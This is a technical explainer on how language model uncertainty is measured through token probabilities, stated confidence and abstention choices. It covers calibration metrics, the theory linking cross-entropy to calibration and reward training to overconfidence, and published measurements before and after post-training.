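# Token probabilities, stated confidence and choices as measures of uncertainty in language models

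## Three ways to read a language model's uncertainty

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that have gone through further training. When a model answers a question, researchers can estimate how sure it is in three ways. They can read the probabilities it computed while producing the answer. They can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Or they can give it a choice with something at stake, such as whether to answer or decline, and infer its confidence from what it does. The three methods often give different results for the same answer, and the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant affects each of them differently.

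In a hypothetical example, a model picks B on a multiple-choice question with four options, giving the letter B a probability of 0.97. When the user asks how sure it is, it writes "80%". The prompt also sets a scoring rule of one point for a right answer, minus nine for a wrong one and zero for abstaining. Under this rule, the model should answer if it is 97% sure but abstain if it is 80% sure. The same network produces both numbers moments apart, so it matters what each is a probability of.

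### From logits to token probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. For any input the network computes one number for each token in its vocabulary, the token's logit, which can be negative or positive and is higher for likelier continuations. A last step, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the formula for a token k with logit x(k):

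p(k) = exp(x(k)/T) / Σ exp(x(i)/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive and keeps the order of the logits, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1. Suppose B has a logit of 4.6, the other three letters each have a logit of 0, and we ignore the rest of the vocabulary. With T = 1, B contributes about 99.5 to the sum and the others contribute 1 each, so B gets a probability of 99.5/102.5, or about 0.97.

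T is the temperature, which the user sets. At T = 2 the same logits give B a probability of 0.77, and at T = 0.5 more than 0.999. The 0.97 therefore depends on the temperature as well as the model. Keeling and Street suggest that if any temperature is non-arbitrary, it is the one used during training, typically 1. In temperature scaling, researchers correct a model's probabilities by fitting a single value of T on questions with known answers, which makes the probabilities less or more extreme.

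To write text, the model picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs again. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Fifty tokens at 0.8 each give about 0.000014, which reflects the answer's length more than the model's uncertainty. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) therefore uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.8 for the fifty-token answer.

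### Base models and post-training

A base model has learned only to predict text. During training it receives a passage and gives probabilities for the next token, and a loss function penalises it more the less probability it gave to the token that actually came next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens. The resulting model continues text rather than answering requests. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, shows a base model that receives an instruction and carries on writing as if the instruction were the start of a document. At this stage, the 0.97 is a forecast of how likely B is to be the next token in a text like this one.

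Everything after that is post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete pipeline from the Allen Institute for AI, including the data and intermediate models of each stage. The first pretraining stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger reasoning model, with 32 billion parameters, all base training took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. The post-training had three steps.

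Instruction tuning, or supervised finetuning, still trains the model to predict the next token, but on pairs of a prompt and a good response. This teaches the model to respond to prompts.

Preference training starts from judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict people's preferences. Training then makes the language model more likely to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization, the method used for Olmo 3, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats both methods as types of preference finetuning.

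Reinforcement learning on checked answers uses a program, rather than human preferences, to score responses. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a fixed rule-based checker that gives each finished response a binary reward. In mathematics, the checker may compare the response with a reference answer. Reasoning models, which write a long thinking trace before they answer, are commonly trained this way.

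After the last two steps, the softmax still outputs numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, but the model is no longer purely a text predictor, and post-training changes how well its token probabilities match the facts. Base training and post-training are also not completely separate. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed instruction data and thinking traces into a late stage of base training to prepare the model for post-training, so a base model of this kind has already seen a good deal of assistant-like text.

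### Token probability and sampling confidence

Token probability is easiest to use on multiple-choice questions, because one letter stands for a whole answer. There are still two ways to compute it, and *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses both. The raw probability is that of the chosen letter among all tokens. The normalised probability divides this by the total for the permitted letters. For example, if B has a raw probability of 0.90 and 7% of the probability goes to tokens other than the permitted letters, such as "The" at the start of a sentence, then B has a normalised probability of 0.97. If a wrong answer loses nine points, that difference alone would be enough to put the decision to answer in doubt.

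Open questions are harder because the probability of the right answer is spread over many wordings. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of asking for the capital of France, which a model may answer with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Keeling and Street describe the same problem for a yes-or-no question. The probability of "Yes" is too narrow a measure, since "sure" and "absolutely" also affirm. Adding up the probabilities of all affirmative tokens still leaves some probability on irrelevant tokens such as "triangle". Dividing that sum by the total for yes-like and no-like tokens excludes the irrelevant ones, but it also excludes "probably" and "unsure", which do express an attitude to the question. There is also no obvious rule for combining 70% on "Yes" with 12% on "probably".

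To measure sampling confidence, a researcher asks the model the same question many times, groups the answers by meaning and calculates the share in one group. In an example from Keeling and Street, a model asked 100 times who directed *Fight Club* answers David Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, so its sampling confidence in Fincher is 40%. Nakkiran and colleagues define the probability that this share estimates as the sum of p(z | x) over every string z that has meaning k, where x is the prompt. They estimate it from samples at temperature 1, using a second language model to reduce each answer to a short canonical form.

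Sampling confidence, as defined here, is closely related to token probability because it adds up the probabilities of strings. The two are nearly equal when the model answers a multiple-choice question directly with a letter at temperature 1. If B has probability 0.97, about 97 of 100 samples will be B, and sampling only adds noise. The two measures differ when the model reasons first. Once a thinking trace has concluded that the answer is B, the letter B will usually have a probability near 1, however good or bad the trace is. Fresh samples of the whole trace show how often the reasoning ends at B, which is also different from the probability of B before the trace. However, sampling confidence shares the weakness of the token probabilities it is built from. A low temperature, or a sampling rule that cuts off unlikely tokens, forces the answers to agree and makes almost any model look sure.

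An answer's token probability also depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang measured the token probability of the same answers after different prompts, using five open models and four sets of questions. The mean score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence, even though the share of correct answers was the same.

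The 0.97 is the probability that the model outputs the letter B after a particular prompt at a particular temperature. Reading it as the probability that B is *correct* assumes that the probability the model assigns to B matches how likely B is to be true. That may be a good assumption for some models and some questions, but the softmax does not guarantee it.

### Stated confidence

A model asked how likely its answer is to be right can reply with a percentage, a decimal or a phrase. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a 2026 paper, uses a prompt with ten phrases, each tied to a range, from "No chance" for 0 to 10% up to "Almost certain" for 90 to 100%. The 80% in the invented case would fall on the border between "Very good chance" and "Highly likely".

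Stated confidence has the advantage of being about whether an answer is correct, for example that B is correct with probability 0.8, while the token probability only concerns a letter. But the model produces this claim by drawing tokens, as it does all its text, and another draw might have been 85%. For this reason, Keeling and Street object to taking a single report at face value. They find it more plausible to infer something from a hundred reports that nearly all fall between 93% and 97%, though they see no established mechanism that would link even such a cluster to an inner degree of confidence. The obvious rival explanation is imitation, since a model could write "80%" because people tend to write such figures after such answers, and if those people were well calibrated, the model would be too.

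Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, use a hybrid method. They show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and call the probability of (A) P(True). This is a token probability, so it still depends on wording, but the token now represents a judgement about whether an answer is true. For the invented question, P(True) could be 0.97, 0.80 or another value, because the other two numbers don't determine it.

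### Choices, and the threshold for answering

An older tradition, which Keeling and Street trace to the statistician Leonard Savage, derives degrees of belief from choices. If an agent's preferences between gambles are consistent enough, the agent can be described as maximising expected utility with a definite set of probabilities. On this view, the agent's probabilities are just the ones in that description. The simplest gamble for a language model is whether to answer a question. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the model +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and state this scoring in the prompt.

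Let p be the probability that the answer is right. Answering then has an expected score of

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays when p(1 + λ) is greater than λ, that is, when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the abstention threshold. With no penalty, the threshold is 0 and a wrong guess scores no worse than abstaining. The threshold rises to 0.5 with a penalty of 1, 0.9 with a penalty of 9, and 0.99 with a penalty of 99.

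In the invented case, the threshold is 9/10. If the 80% is the probability of being right, answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0, so the model should abstain. If the 0.97 is the probability of being right, the expected score is 0.97 − 0.03 × 9 = +0.7, so it should answer.

If the model answers and is maximising its score, its choice shows only that the implied probability is at least 0.9, so it could be 0.91 or 0.999. If it abstains, the implied probability is at most 0.9, which is consistent with both 80% and 5%. Choices at other penalties narrow the range. A model that answers at a penalty of 3 and abstains at a penalty of 9 has an implied probability between 0.75 and 0.9. A model that acted on its stated 80% would switch from answering to abstaining at a penalty of 4, and one that acted on 0.97 would keep answering until the penalty passed 32. If a model abstains at a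 lower penalty but answers the same question at a higher one, no single probability fits both choices.

This assumes that the model chooses according to the stated payoffs. Post-training gives assistants habits, and a habit of always being helpful can act like a hidden penalty for abstaining. If that penalty is two points, abstaining scores −2 instead of 0, and with a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer, the threshold for answering falls from 0.9 to (9 − 2)/10 = 0.7. A model with p = 0.8 would then answer, because its expected score of −1 is better than −2. An observer who relied on the stated payoffs would wrongly infer a confidence above 0.9. A habit of caution raises the threshold. Some models may answer every question regardless of the payoffs, in which case their choices carry no information about p.

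Hence a model's choice to answer under a penalty of 9 does not show that its stated 80% was insincere. The model might base the decision on something nearer to 0.97 and not use the stated figure at all, a possibility that Wang and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations, or it might act on the 80% under different payoffs. Decision-level uncertainty, the uncertainty that a model's choices imply, always depends on what the model stands to gain or lose.

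### Calibration and discrimination

One answer cannot show whether 0.97 or 80% was the better estimate, because B is either right or wrong. Comparing them requires many answers. A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 75 are correct, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

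Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weight each difference by the bin's share of the answers. With only the 100 answers at 90%, the ECE is 0.15. Adding another 100 answers at 60%, of which 60 are right, lowers it to 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075, although the answers at 90% are as overconfident as before. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while Wang and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, so ECE figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

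The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better, and a forecaster who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. The 100 answers stated with 90% confidence score 0.75 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.9² = 0.21. If the model had said 75% each time, the score would have been 0.1875.

Neither correction would help anyone tell the 75 right answers from the 25 wrong ones. This ability is called discrimination, and it is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration. This can be an advantage for token probabilities, because ECE treats a score as the probability of being correct,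 and Kim and Kang point out that a token score need not be one.

The extreme case is a forecaster who says 60% for every answer, when 60% of the answers are right. For comparison, two other forecasters each rate 100 answers, of which 60 are right. A "sorting" forecaster says 90% for 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% for the other 50, of which 15 are right. A "loud" forecaster says 90% for every right answer and 70% for every wrong one.

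| Forecaster | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: always 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Sorting: 90% or 30% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Loud: 90% if right, 70% if wrong | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The loud forecaster separates them perfectly but has a very high expected calibration error (ECE). It still gets a better Brier score than the constant forecaster because the Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination.

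The constant and sorting forecasters both have an ECE of zero, but they score differently when a wrong answer loses 3 points and the threshold for answering is 0.75. The constant forecaster's confidence is always below the threshold, so it abstains on every question and scores 0. The sorting forecaster answers the 50 questions on which its confidence is 90%. It gains 45 points for right answers and loses 15 for wrong ones, for a score of 30.

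## Why training on text yields calibrated token probabilities and training on rewards need not

If a base model's token probabilities are calibrated, the cause must be its training, and in particular the loss function, because the softmax does not ensure that tokens given a probability of 0.97 come next 97% of the time. For each token of a training text, the cross-entropy loss is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave that token. The loss is 0 if q was 1, 0.69 if q was 0.5 and 4.6 if q was 0.01.

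### The cross-entropy argument

Suppose a certain kind of passage continues with "yes" 70% of the time and with "no" 30% of the time, and the model can find nothing in the passages that separates the two groups. It then has to give "yes" the same probability q in all of them, and its average loss is

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.7. Moving away from 0.7 in either direction raises the loss:

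| Probability given to "yes" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 |

At 0.99, the model's loss is slightly lower on each "yes" passage, but its loss on each "no" passage rises from 1.2 to 4.6. For any frequency f of "yes", the average loss is lowest at q = f. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. The Brier score is another, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

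Some natural-looking scores are not highest when the model gives the true probabilities. If one token is right 70% of the time and another is right the other 30%, the model can give them probabilities q and 1 − q. If its score were the probability it gave to the right token, its average score would be 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which keeps rising until q = 1. Average reward is also linear in the model's probabilities, which is why training on rewards behaves so differently from training on text.

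Training on text calibrates token probabilities to frequencies in the text. If 70% of the passages on a subject repeat a misconception, the loss is lowest when the model gives the misconception a probability of 0.7. Low loss therefore makes token probabilities match the truth only where the text is mostly true.

### From tokens to meanings

The two-outcome case applies directly to multiple-choice questions. It is not enough for open questions, because the loss is computed on tokens, not their meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation of why calibration might still appear at the level of meaning.

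Nakkiran and colleagues use sampling confidence, which groups strings into classes by meaning. The model's answer is the class with the largest total probability, and its confidence is that total. Calibration here concerns only this leading class, so a runner-up with 20% probability need not be right 20% of the time. They consider calibration for every class too strong a property to hold in general.

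Suppose a model has 70% confidence on a set of questions and is right on 60% of them. Whenever the leading class has 70%, multiplying the probability of every string in that class by 0.643 and then rescaling all probabilities to total 1 would lower the class to 60%. This would reduce the average loss per answer by 0.023. The relative probabilities of different wordings within a class stay the same, so the model doesn't need to get better at predicting how someone will phrase the answer.

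Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when its loss there can't be lowered by raising or lowering the probability of the leading class by an amount that depends only on the confidence. If the factor applied to the leading class is written as exp(τ), then τ = 0 leaves the model unchanged, and the slope of the loss at that point equals confidence minus accuracy, here 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. When the slope isn't zero, a small change in τ lowers the loss. When it is zero, no change does, because the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of τ. The theorem holds for any model and any way of sorting responses into classes. A more general version links being nearly calibrated to having a loss that such changes can barely lower.

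In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use a simpler form of the same reasoning. They take all the strings to which the model gives a probability above a chosen threshold and multiply those probabilities by a factor s. At s = 1, the size of the loss's slope equals the difference between the share of the model's output that falls in this set and the share of the training text that does. If the difference is not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss. This is a weak kind of calibration because it involves only one threshold. Kalai and colleagues note that even a model that spreads its probability evenly over all strings would satisfy it.

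### What the model has to predict before it writes

The theorem relates calibration to loss but does not show that real base models have reached the point where no such change would lower the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues rely on two conjectures to argue that they have, each supported by a proof of a weaker claim.

They conjecture that base training makes every easy improvement to the loss, meaning every one the model could learn with light further training. This is a much weaker assumption than that the model has reached the lowest possible loss. It is plausible for large calibration gaps, but the benefit of correcting a gap shrinks fast as the gap gets smaller. Correcting a gap of ten points lowered the loss by 0.023 in the example above, while correcting a gap of two points, from 62% to 60%, would lower it by less than 0.001. Gaps that small add so little to the loss that training may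 not remove them, so the argument supports approximate calibration at best.

Nakkiran and colleagues also conjecture which changes are easy. The correction applies to whole answers, but the model writes one token at a time, so it has to start correcting at the first token. Suppose a response can open with "Paris", "Rome" or "The", and that after "The" the chance of a Paris answer is still 70%. To bring Paris answers down from 70% to 60%, the model must cut the probability of "Paris" by a seventh, raise that of "Rome" by a third, and keep that of "The" the same, making the correction later in the sentence. To get these adjustments right, the model must know, for each possible next token, how likely the response is to end as a Paris answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could compute the corrected token probabilities from this information, but not that training would find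 the circuit.

Their condition for calibration is therefore that the model can predict its own distribution over answers from the question alone, before it begins to write. It does not have to identify the correct answer. To test whether a model meets the condition, they train a small add-on to produce, from the question alone, the answers that the model itself would give. If the add-on learns this easily, the base model should be calibrated on those questions. The test needs no answer key, and the condition includes no requirement for size or skill. A weak model is calibrated if it gives its answers 10% confidence and gets 10% of them right.

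The theory leads to three predictions, which their own experiments largely support:

- Base models that answer directly, in a word or a sentence, should be calibrated. The same reasoning covers instruction tuning, which also uses cross-entropy.
- Reinforcement learning and preference training can break calibration, because they optimise something other than cross-entropy. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after such training, but it does not rule it out either.
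- Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out steps before answering, can break calibration even in a base model. On a hard mathematics problem, the model usually cannot predict its final answer until it has worked through the steps.

The third prediction is awkward because reasoning helps by reaching answers that the model could not have given immediately, and the condition fails in those cases.

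### How maximising a reward sharpens probabilities

In reinforcement learning, a response y earns a reward r(y), and training raises the average reward. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y)/p(y)) over the trained model's responses, where p is the starting model's probability and π the trained model's. Training then maximises

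E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ p)

and the maximum lies at

π(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Take a group of questions that the model cannot tell apart. Answer A is right on 60% of them and answer B on the other 40%. The base model is calibrated and gives A a probability of 0.60. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Because the model has to treat all these questions alike, A earns 0.6 on average and B earns 0.4. If q is the new probability of A, training maximises

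0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) − β[q ln(q/0.6) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.4)]

The reward part is a straight line in q, and only the penalty keeps q away from 1. Setting the slope to zero gives

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(0.6/0.4) + (0.6 − 0.4)/β

With β = 0.1 the right-hand side is 0.405 + 2 = 2.405, so q is about 0.92. Answer A is still right on 60% of the questions, which leaves the token probability overconfident by 32 points. The result depends heavily on β:

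| β | Probability of A after training | Share of questions on which A is right |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.60 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 60% |
| 0 (no penalty) | 1.00 | 60% |

At β = 0.1, the training works as intended, raising the share of randomly drawn answers that are right from 52% to 58%, because the model picks the better option more often. But the cross-entropy on the right answers worsens from 0.67 to 1.05. The penalty pulls the model back towards the starting model's probabilities, whether or not those were accurate, so it doesn't specifically protect calibration.

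Sharpening of this kind affects calibration much more than discrimination. Suppose the same training also covers a second group of questions, on which A is right 90% of the time. The probability of A on these questions rises from 0.90 to 0.99996. This is still higher than the first group's 0.92, so the groups keep their order and AUROC does not change. Temperature scaling can correct much of the miscalibration. A temperature of about 5.9 returns 0.92 to 0.60, but it turns 0.99996 into 0.85 rather than 0.90, so a single temperature does not correct both groups exactly.

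All of this depends on the model being unable to tell the questions apart. If reward training also teaches it which questions call for A and which for B, its probabilities and accuracy can both approach 1, and it may end up calibrated. Preference training adds a further risk, because the reward is a prediction of what people like. If the reward model scores B 0.2 higher than A because of B's style, the same formula gives B a probability of 0.83, although B is right on only 40% of the questions.

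### Grading that rewards guessing

A calibrated model can still produce many falsehoods. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it gives each date a probability of about 1/365. When it has to write a date, it draws one at random and is almost certainly wrong. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) makes this point about base models in general, and Kalai and colleagues later extended it to models that can also say "I don't know". In their idealised setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

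Developers therefore have a good reason to move a model away from the text distribution in post-training, since this can replace guesses with "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model which makes no errors cannot be calibrated by their measure, which compares the model's output with the training text. A model that says "I don't know" where the text would have had a date counts as miscalibrated by this measure, even if its confidence in the answers it does give is accurate.

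Most benchmarks instead encourage models to guess. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so the abstention threshold is zero. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues show that abstaining is never the best response under this grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. For example, suppose two models each know 60 answers out of 100. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 8 of them right. The model that guesses scores 68 with 32 errors, and the model that abstains scores 60 with no errors.

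Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rank an abstention below a response containing made-up facts. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, adds an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

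Kalai and colleagues argue that these scores shape models because developers use them to choose data, architectures and algorithms. Other published scores do little to offset this influence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families, though they caution that they may have missed isolated cases.

The same grading can also serve as the reward in training. Suppose the base model in the example above says "I don't know" 30% of the time and divides the remaining 70% between A and B in the same proportion as before. If abstaining earns 0 and β is 0.1, the formula reduces "I don't know" from 30% to 0.2%. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, A earns −3 on average and B earns −5, and the same formula makes the model abstain practically every time. Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question,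 and whether models respond to such penalties is an empirical question.

Under right-or-wrong grading, even a perfectly calibrated model would guess on every question if it maximised its score. This grading can therefore explain why a model rarely abstains without implying that its token probabilities are wrong.

### Effect size, unfamiliar questions and stated confidence

We can't predict from these arguments how much calibration a real model will lose, so the loss has to be measured. The formula for π describes the end point of ideal training, but actual runs stop earlier. They also reward whole responses, often with long reasoning, and update a network in which changing one kind of answer affects others. Even in the example, overconfidence ranged from 5 to 39 points for β between 0.05 and 1.

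The guarantee for base models also weakens on unfamiliar questions. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues strictly applies only to questions drawn from the model's training distribution. They suggest that base training is broad enough for a model to behave as if it had trained on common question sets, but they expect exceptions such as TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. A model with low loss on a mixture of subjects could also be overconfident in law and underconfident in chemistry, yet calibrated over both together. To be calibrated in each, it must also be able to recognise which subject a question belongs to. When Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question, the predictions carried over partly to new kinds of task but were less well calibrated there.

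The theory does not cover stated confidence, and Nakkiran and colleagues leave open whether stated confidence might become calibrated in a similar way. Cross-entropy does apply to the tokens of a phrase such as "90% sure", but it trains the model to imitate writers. If writers claim 90% after answers that are right 60% of the time, the loss is lowest when the model also claims 90% after such answers.

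Reward training need not correct this. If the reward depends only on the answer, "A, 60% sure" and "A, 90% sure" receive the same reward, and the formula multiplies both their probabilities by the same factor. The probability of A can therefore rise from 0.60 to 0.92 while the confidence the model states after choosing A stays the same. In practice, shared parameters or human raters who prefer a confident tone could also shift the stated confidence, in a direction the formula does not determine.

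## Token calibration measured before and after post-training

Reward training should push token probabilities towards the extremes, but the theory does not give the size of the effect in real models. Researchers measure this effect by asking a model the same questions before and after a stage of post-training. This requires access to both versions' token probabilities, so most of the evidence comes from open models, many of them small or several years old.

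### One temperature for a preference-trained model

Kadavath and colleagues first tested Anthropic base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, where the theory allows for miscalibration. Calibration generally improved with size and with worked examples in the prompt. Even before post-training, it also depended on the question format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and its accuracy and calibration both got worse.

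They then tested a model that they had trained from these base models to be helpful and harmless, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its calibration looked very poor, but dividing its logits by a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations.

With two options, a temperature of T divides the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by T. For a probability of 0.97 the log-odds are 3.48. Dividing by 2.5 gives 1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 0.80. With more options the correction is stronger, because every alternative gains probability:

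| Probability of the chosen option | At T = 2.5, two options | At T = 2.5, four options, the other three equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

A single temperature can undo much of the sharpening from reward training without correcting every group of questions exactly, as the earlier example with two groups showed.

Kadavath and colleagues call this a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot correct.

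### Which step does the damage

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes plots of a commercial assistant's calibration before and after post-training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it as evidence that post-training hurts calibration even when accuracy improves. They also call it an exception, because the recent model reports they reviewed omit calibration. Comparing only the first and last versions of a model can't show which post-training step caused the change.

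Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, studied the steps of post-training separately. They instruction-tuned copies of LLaMA-7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters, for three epochs (passes through the data). They trained some copies on Alpaca, 52,000 instructions and responses that an OpenAI model had generated, and others on 11,000 human-written pairs from OpenAssistant. They cut the two datasets to the same size for a fair comparison. They either updated all the model's parameters or used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of extra ones. Finally, they trained an Alpaca-tuned model for three epochs with reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings of responses.

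All three tests used the probability of a single token. In the first, the model predicted a token at a random position in the Pile, a large collection of text. In the second, it predicted the first token of a name or other entity in Wikipedia passages. In the third, it predicted the option letter in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

Instruction tuning generally increased the expected calibration error on all three tests, and the error grew with further epochs. Updating all parameters on Alpaca increased it most, and training on OpenAssistant increased it less. With LoRA, further epochs often raised the error by only about 0.001. On MMLU, the OpenAssistant models and the LoRA models were better calibrated than the base model after the first epoch. Accuracy stayed roughly stable throughout, so the rise in error mostly reflects a change in confidence. Subsequent reinforcement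 learning did not significantly worsen calibration.

That last result does not show what preference training would do to a well-calibrated model, because the reinforcement learning started from a model whose calibration was already poor. It also used LoRA, which had limited the damage from instruction tuning and may have done the same here.

van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, include a comparison that points the other way. They gave a further round of preference training to Gemma 2 2B, which was already instruction-tuned. Its ECE rose from 0.074 to 0.127 on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 0.122 to 0.178 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Accuracy on GSM8K also fell by 3.1 percentage points, so more wrong answers, rather than higher confidence, may account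 for over half of the increase there. On MultiArith accuracy fell by only 0.3 points.

The broadest comparison comes from Nakkiran and colleagues, who measured sampling confidence instead of the probability of one token. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, drawing 50 responses to each question. The questions came from GSM8K, a harder mathematics set called OpenMathInstruct-2, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Base and post-trained models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after writing out reasoning steps, which gives six combinations:

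| Model | Word or phrase | Sentence | Reasoning steps (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Nearly always well calibrated | Nearly always well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Post-trained | Often overconfident | Often overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

The underconfidence arises because the wrong reasoning traces scatter over different answers. Suppose 30 of 50 traces reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The leading answer then has a confidence of 60%. If this happens on most questions, the leading answer is almost always right, and confidence is far below accuracy.

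Among the base models that answered directly, calibration did not visibly vary with size, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. Earlier studies by Kadavath and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues found that larger base models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. These results need not conflict, because answering with an option letter requires understanding the multiple-choice format, which small models often struggle with. In Zhu and colleagues' tests of Pythia, a family of open base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, every size scored close to chance on MMLU, yet calibration error fell steadily as size increased.

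Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B to separate the effects of post-training methods: the base model, one with supervised instruction tuning, and one with both instruction tuning and direct preference optimization. The last was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. In this family of models, preference optimization worsened calibration, whereas Zhu and colleagues had attributed the problem to instruction tuning.

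### Why instruction tuning harms some models and not others

Instruction tuning and base training both minimise cross-entropy, so the loss function alone can't explain why Zhu and colleagues found that instruction tuning harmed calibration. But cross-entropy favours calibration only on the kind of data the model trains on. They tuned their models on instructions and tested them on general text, Wikipedia and exam questions. A model can reach a low loss on instruction data such as Alpaca without giving accurate probabilities on any of these.

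Several of their results fit this explanation. They found that OpenAssistant responses varied more in meaning than Alpaca's, and that training on them harmed calibration less. LoRA, which they suggest helps a model forget less of its earlier training, also did less harm.

A better test would match the tuning data to the test questions. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues tuned a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on 500 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set, to give the correct option directly. On other questions from the same set, its ECE fell from 0.299 to 0.074. Supervised tuning on matched data can greatly improve calibration, although this model also stopped reasoning before it answered.

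But a mismatch between tuning data and test data is not always harmful. Tuning improved the same model's calibration on OpenBookQA, another multiple-choice set, which it had not trained on. Its ECE there fell from 0.190 to 0.046, possibly because the format was the same. The instruction-tuned Mistral model provides stronger evidence that a mismatch can be harmless, because it remained fairly well calibrated on general trivia and mathematics benchmarks.

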